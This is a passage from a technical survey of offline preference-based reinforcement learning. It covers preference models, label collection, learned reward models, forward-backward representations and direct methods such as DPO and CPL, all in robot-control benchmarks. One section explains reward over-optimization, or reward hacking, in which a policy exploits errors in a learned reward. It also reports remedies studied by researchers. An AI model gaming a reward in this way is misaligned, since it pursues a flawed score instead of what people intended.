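G = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ).

Both clips have a partial return of −2 if we ignore discounting, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a coin flip.

The regret model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each segment's return with its negated regret. Regret measures how far the segment falls short of the best possible behavior, and it equals the summed advantage with the sign reversed:

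regret = Σ γᵗ (V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ,aₜ)),

where V\* and Q\* are the values under the best policy. Moving toward the handle has a regret of 0. Each step away wastes one step and requires another to undo it, so the second clip has a regret of 4, and the model gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a pair of segments with the same figures, partial returns of −2 for both and a regret of 4 for the worse one.

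If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the intermediate values cancel:

regret = V\*(start) − (rewards in the segment + V\*(end)).

The regret model scores a clip on where it starts and ends as well as on the rewards in between. If both clips start in the same state and run until the task is over, the extra terms drop out and the two models predict the same preferences. Researchers usually treat two chatbot answers to the same prompt this way, so the distinction matters more in robotics.

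Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). It predicted people's choices better than partial return, and changes in state value carried information about those choices that partial return missed. However, Hejna and colleagues note that earlier algorithms based on regret had been tested only in simple grid worlds. They also learned that a single person had produced one set of human labels for D4RL's walking robot by following rules planned in advance, and such labels may not fit the regret model at all. Both models also require the labeler's discount factor, which is hard to explain to labelers.

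Choosing the wrong preference model may do less damage than expected. If labels follow regret but an algorithm assumes partial return, the "reward" it learns is an estimate of the advantage. Hejna and colleagues prove that if this estimate has no error, it leads to the same optimal policy.

### Segment length and number of labels

Hejna and colleagues used 64-step segments on Meta-World. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right length depends on the task. Its policy for fitting a square nut onto a rod succeeded 54% of the time when aligned with 100-step segments, 71% with 150 and 72% with 200. A short clip may show nothing worth judging, but in a long one a single label has to account for more actions. Some training methods also need a lot of memory to process a long segment.

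The number of comparisons per segment varies even more. In dense labeling, the labeler compares every pair of sampled segments. Hejna and colleagues used 2,500 segments for this, which required 3,123,750 comparisons. Sparse labeling uses one comparison for every two segments, so their 20,000 segments required only 10,000 comparisons.

At four seconds per comparison, a person would need about 11 hours to label the sparse set and almost 3,500 hours to label the dense one. People can realistically provide dense labels only by ranking the segments. Sorting 2,500 segments takes at least 25,000 comparisons, or about 27 hours, and the ranking implies the other labels if the person's judgments are consistent.

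Hejna and colleagues' method generally did better with dense labels, even though the smaller set of segments covered fewer states and actions. In a separate test with 5,000 segments, adding comparisons per segment helped on five of six tasks. For D4RL, Hejna and colleagues had only 100 or 500 human labels, so they trained a model to predict the preferred segment and used its predictions to label the dataset densely. This gives the algorithm more pairs to train on but adds no human judgments.

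| Setting | Labeler | Comparisons per task |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, selected pairs | Program | 10 |
| D4RL running robots | People | 100 or 500 |
| Robomimic | Program with the true rewards | 1,000 or 5,000 |
| Meta-World, sparse | Program with a trained Q-function | 10,000 |
| Meta-World, images | Vision-language model | 10,000 |
| Meta-World, dense | Program with a trained Q-function | 3,123,750 |

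### Choosing which pairs to show

The simplest approach is to draw pairs of clips at random. Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2022, can also search the dataset for informative pairs. It trains several reward models on the labels collected so far and picks the pair on which their predictions differ most. If one model gives the left clip a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 20%, either answer will be strong evidence against one of them.

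The drawback is that OPRL's queries may cover behavior that no good policy would choose. Suppose two actions lead to a dead end and have very uncertain rewards, while two others lead to states with high returns. The reward models disagree most about the dead-end actions, but learning which of those is better doesn't help the robot.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by asking about simulated behavior. Their method, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

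1. Train an ensemble of simulators on the offline dataset.
2. Train several reward models on the labels collected so far.
3. For each reward model, train a policy in the simulator, with a MOPO-style penalty where the simulators disagree.
4. Run these policies in the simulator and show the labeler the two trajectories whose predicted preference is most uncertain.

Every policy in step 3 is optimal under some plausible reward, so the questions concentrate on behavior that might be optimal. The table shows how many labels each method needed to get within 20 points of the optimal policy, on a scale of 0 to 100.

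| Task | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | Not reached | 642 | 225 |

Sim-OPRL needed 65% fewer labels than OPRL's uncertain pairs on the sepsis task, and 23% to 30% fewer on the maze, grid and HalfCheetah tasks. Pace and colleagues point out that clinicians could judge synthetic patients instead of real records. But the trajectories have to be realistic enough to judge, which may be harder to achieve with robot video than with a table of vital signs.

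OPRIDE, from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, goes back to recorded segments but compares estimates of long-run value instead of reward. It trains two reward models and uses IQL to train a value function for each. It then chooses the pair that maximizes

|(V₁(left) − V₂(left)) − (V₁(right) − V₂(right))|.

Suppose the first value function gives the left clip 0.9 and the right clip 0.3, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.8. The expression equals 1.0, and the label will support one value function over the other. If the second gave them 0.4 and −0.2, the expression would be 0. The two functions would still disagree about absolute values, but both would rate the left clip 0.6 higher, so there would be no point in asking for a label.

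OPRIDE scored an average of 83 on seven Meta-World tasks, compared with 58 for random pairs and 57 for pairs chosen by reward disagreement, using ten labels per task and the same training method. Two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, account for about two thirds of OPRIDE's advantage over random pairs. Reward disagreement was no better than random selection here, although it had saved many labels in Pace and colleagues' experiments. Ten labels may be too few for disagreement between reward models to be informative.

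Some of these tasks hardly need labels. When Yang, Hu and colleagues set every reward to zero, the same offline algorithm scored 58 on pushing an object, compared with 59 for OPRIDE. On sweeping, the scores were 29 and 79, so the labels clearly mattered there. OPRIDE's score for hammering rose from 50 with 10 labels to 76 with 20 and 79 with 30, and barely changed between 30 and 100 labels. The team also recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each made 50 comparisons per Atari game. OPRIDE scored highest on all five games, with 257 on Breakout compared with 126 for OPRL.

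Whether such savings are worthwhile depends on who does the labeling. Reducing 100 robot comparisons to 10 saves about six minutes if each takes four seconds, and the labeler may have to wait between questions while the models retrain. If a doctor needs ten minutes for each judgment, the same reduction saves 15 hours.

### Labels from programs and vision-language models

A scripted teacher is a program that labels pairs using information a real robot wouldn't have. Hejna and colleagues first trained an agent to succeed at each task every time, partly through online practice, and then used its Q-function to calculate regret. This approach is good for testing an alignment method under controlled conditions but useless for a new task, because anyone who has such an agent already has the policy they want.

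Vision-language models need only images and a description of the task to label pairs. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed Google's Gemini the first, middle and last frames of both segments in a pair. They asked it to describe and compare the two sequences, then give a final label. Labeling 10,000 pairs took about 10 hours, or 3.6 seconds per pair, about as long as the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study took.

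The table compares policies trained on Gemini's labels with policies trained on correct ones. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Correct labels from Gemini | Success with Gemini's labels | Success with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70 | 85 | 87 |
| Sweep Into | 69 | 66 | 84 |
| Plate Slide | 81 | 59 | 57 |
| Door Open | 70 | 71 | 85 |

Gemini made about as many labeling mistakes on Drawer Open as on Sweep Into, but they lowered performance by 2 percentage points on one and 18 on the other. The damage evidently depends on more than accuracy, probably on which pairs Gemini gets wrong. The experiments used Gemini 1.5, and current models may well label more accurately.

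A reward model can also extend a small set of labels. In *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a learned simulator generates new pairs of segments, and an ensemble of reward models trained on the existing labels predicts which segment in each pair is better. LEASE keeps a pair only if the prediction is confident and the models agree, because wrong labels can make training unstable. This filter can't catch a mistake that all the models share.

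### Measuring progress against demonstrations

Progress-Guided Preference Generation (PGPG), a method by Luu, Ton and colleagues, gets its labels by comparing recordings with a few successful demonstrations. An image network converts each frame into a list of features, and frames with similar features count as a match. A recording gets a high progress score only if it has matched the stages of the demonstration in order.

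For example, a demonstration might consist of approaching a handle, gripping it and pulling. If a recording matches these stages with strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, its score is their product, about 0.65. If the robot never grips the handle properly and the second match is only 0.1, the score drops to about 0.08.

This score measures the progress made since the start of the episode, so adding it up over a segment counts early progress repeatedly. Suppose one robot has nearly finished and sits idle at a score of 0.8 for three steps, while another starts at 0.1 and moves through 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The sums are 2.4 and 1.4, which ranks the idle segment higher. PGPG instead subtracts the score just before the segment from the score at its end, which gives 0 for the idle segment and 0.5 for the other.

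This is close to the regret model. If a task gives no reward until the goal, and we ignore discounting and chance, a segment that stops short of the goal has a regret of V\*(start) − V\*(end). PGPG uses visual progress as a substitute for V\*.

Luu, Ton and colleagues tested PGPG on five Robomimic tasks. They pretrained a diffusion policy until it succeeded about 40% of the time, then recorded 500 of its attempts per task. They added about 120 human demonstrations, or 80 for the tool-hanging task, and used 10 to 40 of these demonstrations as references for scoring. The rows below show success rates in percent after alignment and differ only in the source of the labels. CLIP and S3D score how well images or video match a written description, and Robometer is a model trained to estimate robots' progress.

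| Source of labels | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a square nut | Pass a hammer between arms | Hang a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 36 | 62 | 58 | 21 | 31 |
| S3D | 53 | 60 | 63 | 27 | 54 |
| Robometer | 39 | 85 | 40 | 28 | 31 |
| Summed progress | 32 | 71 | 42 | 47 | 41 |
| Difference in progress (PGPG) | 97 | 89 | 72 | 59 | 56 |

On the cube task, alignment using summed progress lowered the policy's success rate from its initial 44%. Labels from the true rewards did about as well as PGPG's on the first three tasks, except for a flow policy on the nut task. PGPG did better on the last two tasks, where the true rewards are sparse and most segments have nearly identical partial returns. Its advantage there is due as much to the weakness of partial return as to its own strength.

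PGPG also takes each segment's best score across the reference demonstrations, since there may be several good ways to do a task. Averaging the scores instead reduced success on the nut task from 72% to 53%. Using SigLIP2 instead of R3M as the image network reduced it more, to 43%, only slightly above the starting policy's 39%. The method may also mislabel tasks in which a robot must move away from the goal before reaching it.

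### Ties and near-ties

A labeler who can't choose can record a tie, which the usual loss treats as half a vote for each segment. Training then pushes the two segments toward equal scores. That makes sense if the segments are equally good, but a tie may only mean that the labeler couldn't see the difference.

The share of ties in Gemini's labels ranged from 3% on Drawer Open to 36% on Plate Slide. Dropping the ties raised success by 1 to 5 percentage points, with the largest gain on Plate Slide. The gains are small compared with the variation between seeds, but they appeared on all four tasks.

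PGPG drops pairs whose progress scores differ by less than a threshold. A higher threshold makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Performance was best at a threshold of 0.6 and fell sharply at 0.95, even though almost all the remaining labels were correct. A very high threshold also leaves only easy comparisons, such as a successful grasp against an idle arm, from which a policy can't learn the difference between a good grasp and a slightly better one.

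### Wrong labels and narrow coverage

Random labeling mistakes weaken alignment. Suppose a careful labeler prefers the better of two actions 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.9. If a quarter of the labels then flip at random, the rate drops to 72.5% and the gap to about 1.0. Under the tilting formula with β = 1, a policy that started evenly split would take the better action 73% of the time instead of 95%. Collecting more labels of the same quality would make the estimate of the smaller gap more precise, but it would not restore the original gap.

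Consistent mistakes are harder to detect. A model that labels clips from three frames each can't penalize a robot for hitting the table between frames. Held-out labels from the same model contain the same mistake, so the problem may go unnoticed until someone watches the aligned policy act.

A preference set can also be accurate but too narrow. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which the labels compare only the first two actions and favor each equally often. A policy that takes the actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these labels perfectly. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 fits them just as well, because the first two actions are still equally likely, but it usually takes the third action, which nobody has judged.

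Poor coverage also raises the number of labels needed. In Pace and colleagues' analysis, this number is roughly proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the acceptable loss and ε_T is the loss that limited offline data would cause even if the true reward were known. If the acceptable loss is 20 points, an increase in ε_T from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of labels needed, and once ε_T reaches 20, no number of labels is enough.

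Luu, Ton and colleagues found a similar limit when they applied PGPG to a large pretrained robot model on ten Libero tasks, with five demonstrations and 20 recorded attempts per task. The average success rate rose from 51% to 72%. But for one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, none of the 20 recorded attempts had succeeded, and the policy's success rate was 3% before alignment and 1% afterward.

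## Aligning through a learned reward

The indirect way to use a preference set is to turn its comparisons into rewards. An engineer trains a reward model on the labeled pairs, uses it to assign a reward to every step in the offline dataset, and then runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. This can let a few hundred labels guide learning from the whole dataset, but it also spreads the reward model's errors across the dataset, and an offline learner can't discover those errors by trying actions in the environment.

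### From comparisons to a policy

The most common version is preference-based IQL:

1. Train a network r̂(s,a) so that its summed rewards predict the labels in D_pref.
2. Apply the network to every state and action in D.
3. Train IQL's value networks on these rewards.
4. Fit the policy by IQL's weighted cloning.

Step 1 uses the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the labeler's choice. When the first segment's rewards sum to 3 and the second's to 1, the loss is 0.13 if the labeler chose the first and 2.13 if the labeler chose the second.

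Training raises the reward of every step in the preferred segment and lowers the reward of every step in the other, all with the same weight, 1 − P. Suppose a robot arm fumbles for 60 steps and then grips the drawer handle in the last four. If a labeler prefers this clip, each fumbling step gets as much credit as each gripping step. Only pairs in which similar fumbling appears in the rejected clip can correct this, and a small preference set may not contain them.

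Only differences between scores affect the labels, so adding 1 to every reward makes no difference when segments have equal length. Ren and Xie (2026) point out in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that such a shift is harmless in their setting, where all episodes have the same length. But if opening the drawer ends the episode, an extra point per step can make leaving the drawer shut earn more total reward than opening it. Researchers often normalize the learned rewards before step 3, and Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) report in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that this choice can change the results considerably.

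### What Preference Transformer changed

The standard reward model assumes that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally in the labeler's judgment. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dropped both assumptions. They score a segment by

Σ wₜ · r̂ₜ,

where the reward r̂ₜ can depend on everything that happened earlier in the segment, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole segment. A transformer computes the rewards, and an attention layer computes weights that add up to 1. The model can therefore attribute a label mostly to the moment when a robot flipped over. The weights matter only while the reward model is learning. To label D, Kim and colleagues give the network the most recent steps and use r̂ₜ alone.

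They supplied the human labels themselves, for 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset. Labeling took them ten minutes or less for most sets. The table shows IQL's average scores when it learned from different rewards.

| Reward | AntMaze | Running robots | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True task reward | 59 | 84 | 79 |
| Standard reward model | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Preference Transformer | 49 | 84 | 75 |

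History matters for some tasks. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to train the one-legged robot Hopper to do a double backflip, which requires a reward that depends on earlier rotations. The standard reward model failed at this task.

The gap on the running robots may be due more to implementation. When Gao and colleagues reimplemented both models and trained them on the same human labels, the standard model averaged 78 and Preference Transformer averaged 81. They did not repeat the maze tests, where Preference Transformer's advantage was largest.

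### How the policy finds the errors

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the main danger with a tiny environment. An agent starts at A or B, passes through C or D, and finishes at E or F. The dataset contains four episodes: A→C→E, A→D→F, B→D→E and B→D→F. The rewards below are invented to fit the paper's example.

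| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A→C | 3 | 3 |
| C→E | 3 | 3 |
| A→D | 2 | 2 |
| D→E | 3 | 5 |
| D→F | 0 | 0 |
| B→D | 5 | 5 |

The learned reward is wrong about one step, but it still ranks all four episodes correctly. The best route from A is A→C→E, worth 6 points. An algorithm that joins pieces of episodes also considers A→D→E, which nobody recorded or labeled. That route is actually worth 5, but the learned reward scores it at 7, so the policy takes it.

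Every action in this example appears in the data, so avoiding untried actions would not help. IQL ignores the values of untried actions, but it does not correct an inflated reward on a recorded one. It can also join pieces of episodes, which is useful in mazes but gives it more chances to find a combination that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, or reward hacking.

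Xu, Suresh and colleagues observed several runs in which the policy's score under the learned reward and its true return moved in opposite directions (*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, 2024; published in a journal as *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies*, 2025). A KL penalty toward a cloned policy did not reliably prevent this. The reward model had learned from a million labeled pairs, so a shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation.

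A reward model that predicts preferences more accurately does not necessarily produce a better policy either. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, a 2026 paper, compared reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences. The policies trained offline with them performed similarly on average across 12 D4RL tasks. The choice of benchmark may partly explain this, since cautious algorithms can do well on some D4RL datasets even with wrong rewards. Still, accuracy on held-out labels is a poor basis for choosing between reward models.

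### Remedies and their measured effects

Gao and colleagues designed hindsight preference learning to keep the reward model from crediting actions for lucky outcomes. In their example, a gamble leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, while a safe action always gives a reward of 0. In three of the four preference pairs, the preferred clip is a gamble that led to the good state. In all 500 training runs, the standard reward model fitted the labels perfectly, but in almost half of them it rated the gamble above the safe action.

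Their reward model also takes a summary of the next several steps as input. A generative model trained on D samples likely futures for each recorded action, and the action's final reward is the average over those futures. If the reward model gives the gamble 3 when it pays off and −1 when it doesn't, the average is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, which is worse than playing safe. The odds come from the unlabeled data, since a small and selective preference set can easily misrepresent them. One drawback is that the sampled futures reflect the behavior policy, so a good action may get a low reward if the recorded agents usually followed it with poor ones.

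On four running-robot datasets, the method averaged 90, compared with 78 for the standard reward model and 100 for the true rewards. On human demonstrations of pen-turning, the method scored 71 and the standard model scored 14. Cloning the preferred segments, which uses no learned reward, scored 36, so training on a learned reward can give worse results than not using one.

Tu and colleagues instead limit how freely the policy joins episodes. Their policy is a Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded actions that led to a requested return. At A, it compares the two recorded episodes that start there and correctly chooses C. A second term in the loss favors actions with high Q-values, and its weight grows from zero during training, so the policy learns from whole episodes before it starts to join them. Tu and colleagues also train several reward models and normalize each one's outputs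 before averaging them.

This method averaged 83 on nine running-robot datasets, compared with 73 for preference-based IQL. Nearly half of the difference comes from one dataset, Hopper medium, where the scores were 91 and 51. An existing combination of Decision Transformer and Q-values reached 78, so the new components added about 5 points.

Xu and colleagues address this with a hard limit on the policy's actions. They clone a policy that outputs one action per state, then allow the final policy to change each component of that action by at most a fixed amount. A KL penalty only discourages unusual actions, and a large reward error can outweigh it. Under the tilting formula with β = 0.5, overestimating an action's reward by 5 points multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With a hard limit, no reward error can move the policy outside the permitted range, although errors inside the range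 still matter.

| Method | Average over nine D4RL datasets |
|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 49 |
| Learned reward, no penalty | 58 |
| Learned reward, KL penalty | 59 |
| Learned reward, IQL | 65 |
| Learned reward, hard limit | 74 |
| True reward, IQL | 81 |

The hard limit helped much more than the KL penalty, but the experiment was not strictly offline. Xu and colleagues trained both methods' policies by running them in the simulator and reported the best policy each method found during training. Both steps require a simulator, which a user may not have. The hard limit also works poorly if the cloned action is a bad center for the permitted range. In the earlier obstacle example, that range may cover mainly the obstacle.

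Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. On the human pen-turning data, IQL with a learned reward scored 14 in Gao and colleagues' experiments and 100 in Tu and colleagues' experiments, which used a different set of human labels. That difference is larger than any improvement claimed for a remedy.

### What theory guarantees

Ren and Xie prove a guarantee for an algorithm more cautious than preference-based IQL. The algorithm searches for rewards and values that fit the data well but make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded behavior. It then improves the policy against this estimate and repeats.

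Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, each episode has H steps, and the preference set contains n pairs of complete episodes. Leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the preference model, the expected loss compared with the best policy is at most about

H² · √(C/n).

C is the coverage coefficient defined earlier, computed here at each step of the episode, so the guarantee requires data on everything the best policy does. With C = 2 and 2,000 pairs, the bound is about 3 points out of 10 for a 10-step task. For a 50-step task, the bound is 79 points, which guarantees nothing because the maximum is 50.

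The proof also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with summed rewards, that both episodes in a pair come independently from the behavior policy, and that the candidate reward functions include the true one. The value network must be able to represent the result of a backup under any candidate reward. The omitted constants can also matter, because labels barely distinguish between large gaps in total reward. For example, a labeler who follows the model prefers an episode that is 10 points better 99.995% of the time and one that is 11 points better 99.998% of the time.

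When each episode gets a single numerical score instead of a comparison, Ren and Xie show that reaching a loss of ε can require on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes. The corresponding lower bound with a reward at every step is H³/ε². If the score records only whether all H stages of a task succeeded, a learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes even with good coverage, or about a million for 20 stages. This is because almost every episode fails, and the score doesn't record where. A labeler who can tell which of two failed attempts got further provides information that this worst case excludes.

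Tu and colleagues' bound assumes a linear environment and has two parts. One part shrinks as the total number of recorded steps grows. The other shrinks only as the number of labeled pairs grows, and halving it takes about four times as many pairs. In this analysis, extra unlabeled data can't make up for a shortage of labels.

Preference-based IQL falls outside these guarantees because it uses the best-fitting reward instead of the least favorable plausible one.

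### Learning where each policy leads

A conventional reward model has to learn both what people want and useful features of the environment from the same few comparisons. Yang and colleagues' *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* introduced FB-PbRL, which first learns the features from reward-free data and then uses preferences to determine a single task vector of 50 or 100 numbers.

The method is based on the successor measure, which describes where a policy leads. For a policy π and a set X of state-action pairs,

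M^π(s,a,X) = the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ · 1[(sₜ,aₜ) is in X],

starting with action a in state s and following π afterward. The bracket equals 1 when the agent is in X and 0 otherwise, so M is a discounted count of future visits.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and hooking the drawer handle leads to one visit to "drawer open" two steps later. The successor measure for that visit is 0.9², or 0.81. Bumping the drawer front leads there only after ten steps, which gives 0.35. To get Q-values, multiply each possible visit's measure by its reward and add up the results:

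Q(s,a) = Σ M^π(s,a,{(s′,a′)}) · r(s′,a′).

If opening the drawer earns 1 point, the Q-values are 0.81 and 0.35. Suppose a designer then subtracts half a point for hitting the drawer front, which the bump does one step later. The bump's Q-value falls to 0.35 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.10. This changes only the rewards, not the predictions of where the policy goes.

A robot has far too many states for a table of M, so the forward-backward method, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, approximates it with two networks:

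M(s,a,{(s′,a′)}) ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s′,a′) · ρ(s′,a′).

Here F and B output vectors, the first dot means their inner product, and ρ is the share of the dataset with that state and action. The forward network F represents where the agent will go from its current position, and the backward network B represents the places it may reach. The task vector z identifies the policy the agent follows.

Putting this approximation into the formula for Q gives

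Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z) · z, where z = the average of B(s,a) · r(s,a) over D.

The policy for z chooses the action that maximizes F(s,a,z) · z. If the networks are accurate, anyone with a reward function can therefore get a policy by calculating one average, without further training.

Yang and colleagues pretrain the networks for 3 million steps on each type of robot and reuse them for all of that robot's tasks. During pretraining, half of the task vectors are random and half are the B vectors of recorded states. The main loss makes the predictions at one step agree with those at the next. Another loss keeps the coordinates of B uncorrelated and on the same scale.

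### Finding the task vector

Preferences do not supply the reward needed for that average, so Yang and colleagues assume that it is a weighted sum of B's coordinates. Given the scaling of B, the weights are then the task vector itself, and r(s,a) = B(s,a) · z. Let b⁺ be the average of B over the preferred segment and b⁻ the average over the rejected one. With a suitable choice of scale, the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair becomes

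log(1 + exp(−z · (b⁺ − b⁻))).

When B is frozen, b⁺ and b⁻ are fixed, and z is the only unknown. The function log(1 + exp(−u)) is convex because its second derivative, P(1 − P), is never negative. Replacing u with a linear function of z keeps it convex, and so does adding up the losses for all pairs. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum. The problem is ordinary logistic regression, with one weight for each coordinate of B.

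For example, if b⁺ is (0.6, 0.2) and b⁻ is (0.2, 0.4), their difference is (0.4, −0.2). Starting from z = 0, the first update raises the first coordinate of z and lowers the second by half as much. If the segments in every pair had the same second coordinate, the labels would provide no information about that coordinate's weight. A convex problem can therefore lack a unique solution, and Yang and colleagues' error bound depends on how well the pairs cover different directions.

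The implemented algorithm solves a slightly different problem. It compares vectors by the angle between them and rescales z to a fixed length after every update. Vectors of a fixed length form a sphere, which is not convex, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. Rescaling is still useful when some z ranks every pair correctly, because without it, making that z longer would always reduce the loss and training would never converge.

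Yang and colleagues' method arguably uses a very small reward model, since B(s,a) · z is itself a learned reward, although they describe the method as avoiding one.

### Why fine-tuning is still needed

A frozen representation must describe every possible task with the same few coordinates. The z that best fits the preferences may also lie far from the vectors of real segments, where F and the policy are less reliable. Yang and colleagues observed this on a walking task. They therefore continue to train F, B and the policy around the current z, while the preference loss adjusts both z and B, so the combined problem is no longer convex.

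They tested the method on 16 simulated tasks, four for each of three robots and four for a point that moves through a maze. The data came from an ExORL agent that explored without a task, with 5 million steps for each type of robot. For each task, a program used the true rewards to label 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments. Each result is an average over five seeds. The table shows average returns, recalculated from the scores for individual tasks.

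| Domain | Best earlier preference method | FB-PbRL, frozen | Same representation, separate reward model | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 714 | 847 |
| PointMass | 337 | 69 | Not reported | 571 |

Two of the published averages do not match the scores in their rows. The frozen version's Cheetah average is published as 345 but should be 424. Correcting it reduces the benefit of fine-tuning on Cheetah from 277 points to 198. The average for OPPO, an earlier method, is published as 201 but should be 251. The separate reward-model comparison also lists 794 for fine-tuned FB-PbRL on Walker, but the individual task scores average 763.

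The fourth column shows results for a version in which Yang and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on the preferences and used it to guide the same kind of forward-backward networks. Across the three robots, this version averaged 617, compared with 399 for the best earlier methods and 744 for FB-PbRL. Almost two thirds of FB-PbRL's gain therefore appeared even with a conventional reward model. The two forward-backward versions followed different training schedules, so the remaining 127 points may not be due entirely to the preference loss.

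The use of exploratory data also favors FB-PbRL. Three of the five earlier methods use IQL, which can only reweight recorded actions, and exploratory data contains little purposeful behavior. Their scores might be much closer to FB-PbRL's on a mix of successful and failed attempts at the intended task.

### Fewer labels, human labels and a missed goal

On Quadruped, reducing the preference set from 2,000 pairs to 200 lowered FB-PbRL's performance by only about 10%. These experiments used 25-step segments, and all the pairs came from the same 400 segments. On Walker, performance also declined gradually, and with fewer than 500 pairs it fell slightly below PSM's. PSM also pretrains on reward-free data but uses true rewards to specify the task.

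Results with human labels are harder to interpret. On two pen-turning datasets, Yang and colleagues found that 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted the true reward, more than if the labels had been random. FB-PbRL still scored 70 and 89, though much of this success may be due to a cloning term they added to the policy's training for this task. On a button-pressing task with 200 human-labeled pairs, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for an earlier method, LiRE.

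FB-PbRL failed most clearly in the point maze, which has four rooms with a goal in each and starts the point in the top-left room. It earned returns of 927, 598 and 753 for three of the goals, but only 6 for the bottom-right goal. The exploring agent had spent most of its time near the start and rarely visited the bottom-right room. Other preference methods scored between 5 and 78 on that goal, and even methods with true rewards reached at most 236, so poor coverage is probably the main cause.

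Yang and colleagues also blame short segments, but the score of 6 came from the experiments with 200-step segments. With 25-step segments, the average was 51, although scores varied widely between seeds. They also checked the representation by trying to reconstruct each task's true reward from B, but this did not reveal the problem, because the bottom-right goal had the smallest error of the 16 tasks. The reward is zero almost everywhere in the data, so a model that always predicted zero would also have had a very small error.

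## Aligning the policy directly on preference pairs

Direct methods align the policy without a separate reward model, whose errors an offline learner can exploit. They adjust the policy until its own action probabilities account for the preference labels. Training then resembles ordinary supervised learning, with no Q-values or bootstrapping. However, each label compares only the two behaviors in its pair, so the policy can fit every label while becoming more likely to produce behavior that nobody has judged.

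### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues start from the tilting formula, π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s), and solve it for the reward:

r(s,a) = β · log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + β · log Z(s).

Read this way, the formula gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best choice. Z(s) is the same for every action in a state, and only differences between rewards affect the labels, so Z(s) cancels when a labeler compares two actions in the same state, or two answers to the same prompt. For a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻, what remains is the margin

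m = β · log(π(a⁺|s)/π_ref(a⁺|s)) − β · log(π(a⁻|s)/π_ref(a⁻|s)),

and the predicted probability of the label is P = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes the average of −log P.

In an earlier example, the reference policy hooked the drawer handle 20% of the time for a reward of 3 and bumped the drawer 80% of the time for a reward of 1. With β = 1, the best policy hooked the handle 65% of the time. For that policy, m = log(0.65/0.2) − log(0.35/0.8), or about 2, which is the true gap between the rewards.

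Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred action and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight β(1 − P). A pair the policy already ranks correctly by a margin of 2 gets a weight of 0.12β, while one it ranks wrongly by the same margin gets 0.88β. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" also proves that DPO can represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can. DPO can't learn an amount added to the reward that depends only on the state, but this doesn't matter because adding it changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

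The reference policy should resemble the policy that produced the answers in the preference pairs. If that policy isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute to imitate the preferred answers.

If every labeler prefers the same action, a larger margin always lowers the loss, whatever the value of β. The best fit therefore gives the rejected action zero probability, and only stopping training early keeps the policy near the reference.

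### Contrastive Preference Learning

Two clips of a robot usually pass through different states, so Z(s) does not cancel and DPO does not apply directly. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), by Hejna and colleagues, assumes that labelers compare clips by regret, or equivalently by summed advantages. An advantage is the value of an action minus the value of its state, so actions in different states can be compared.

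CPL also needs a link between advantages and probabilities. Hejna and colleagues get one from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for staying random by adding −α log π(a|s) to each step's reward. The value of a state under the best policy then becomes

V\*(s) = α · log Σ exp(Q\*(s,a)/α),

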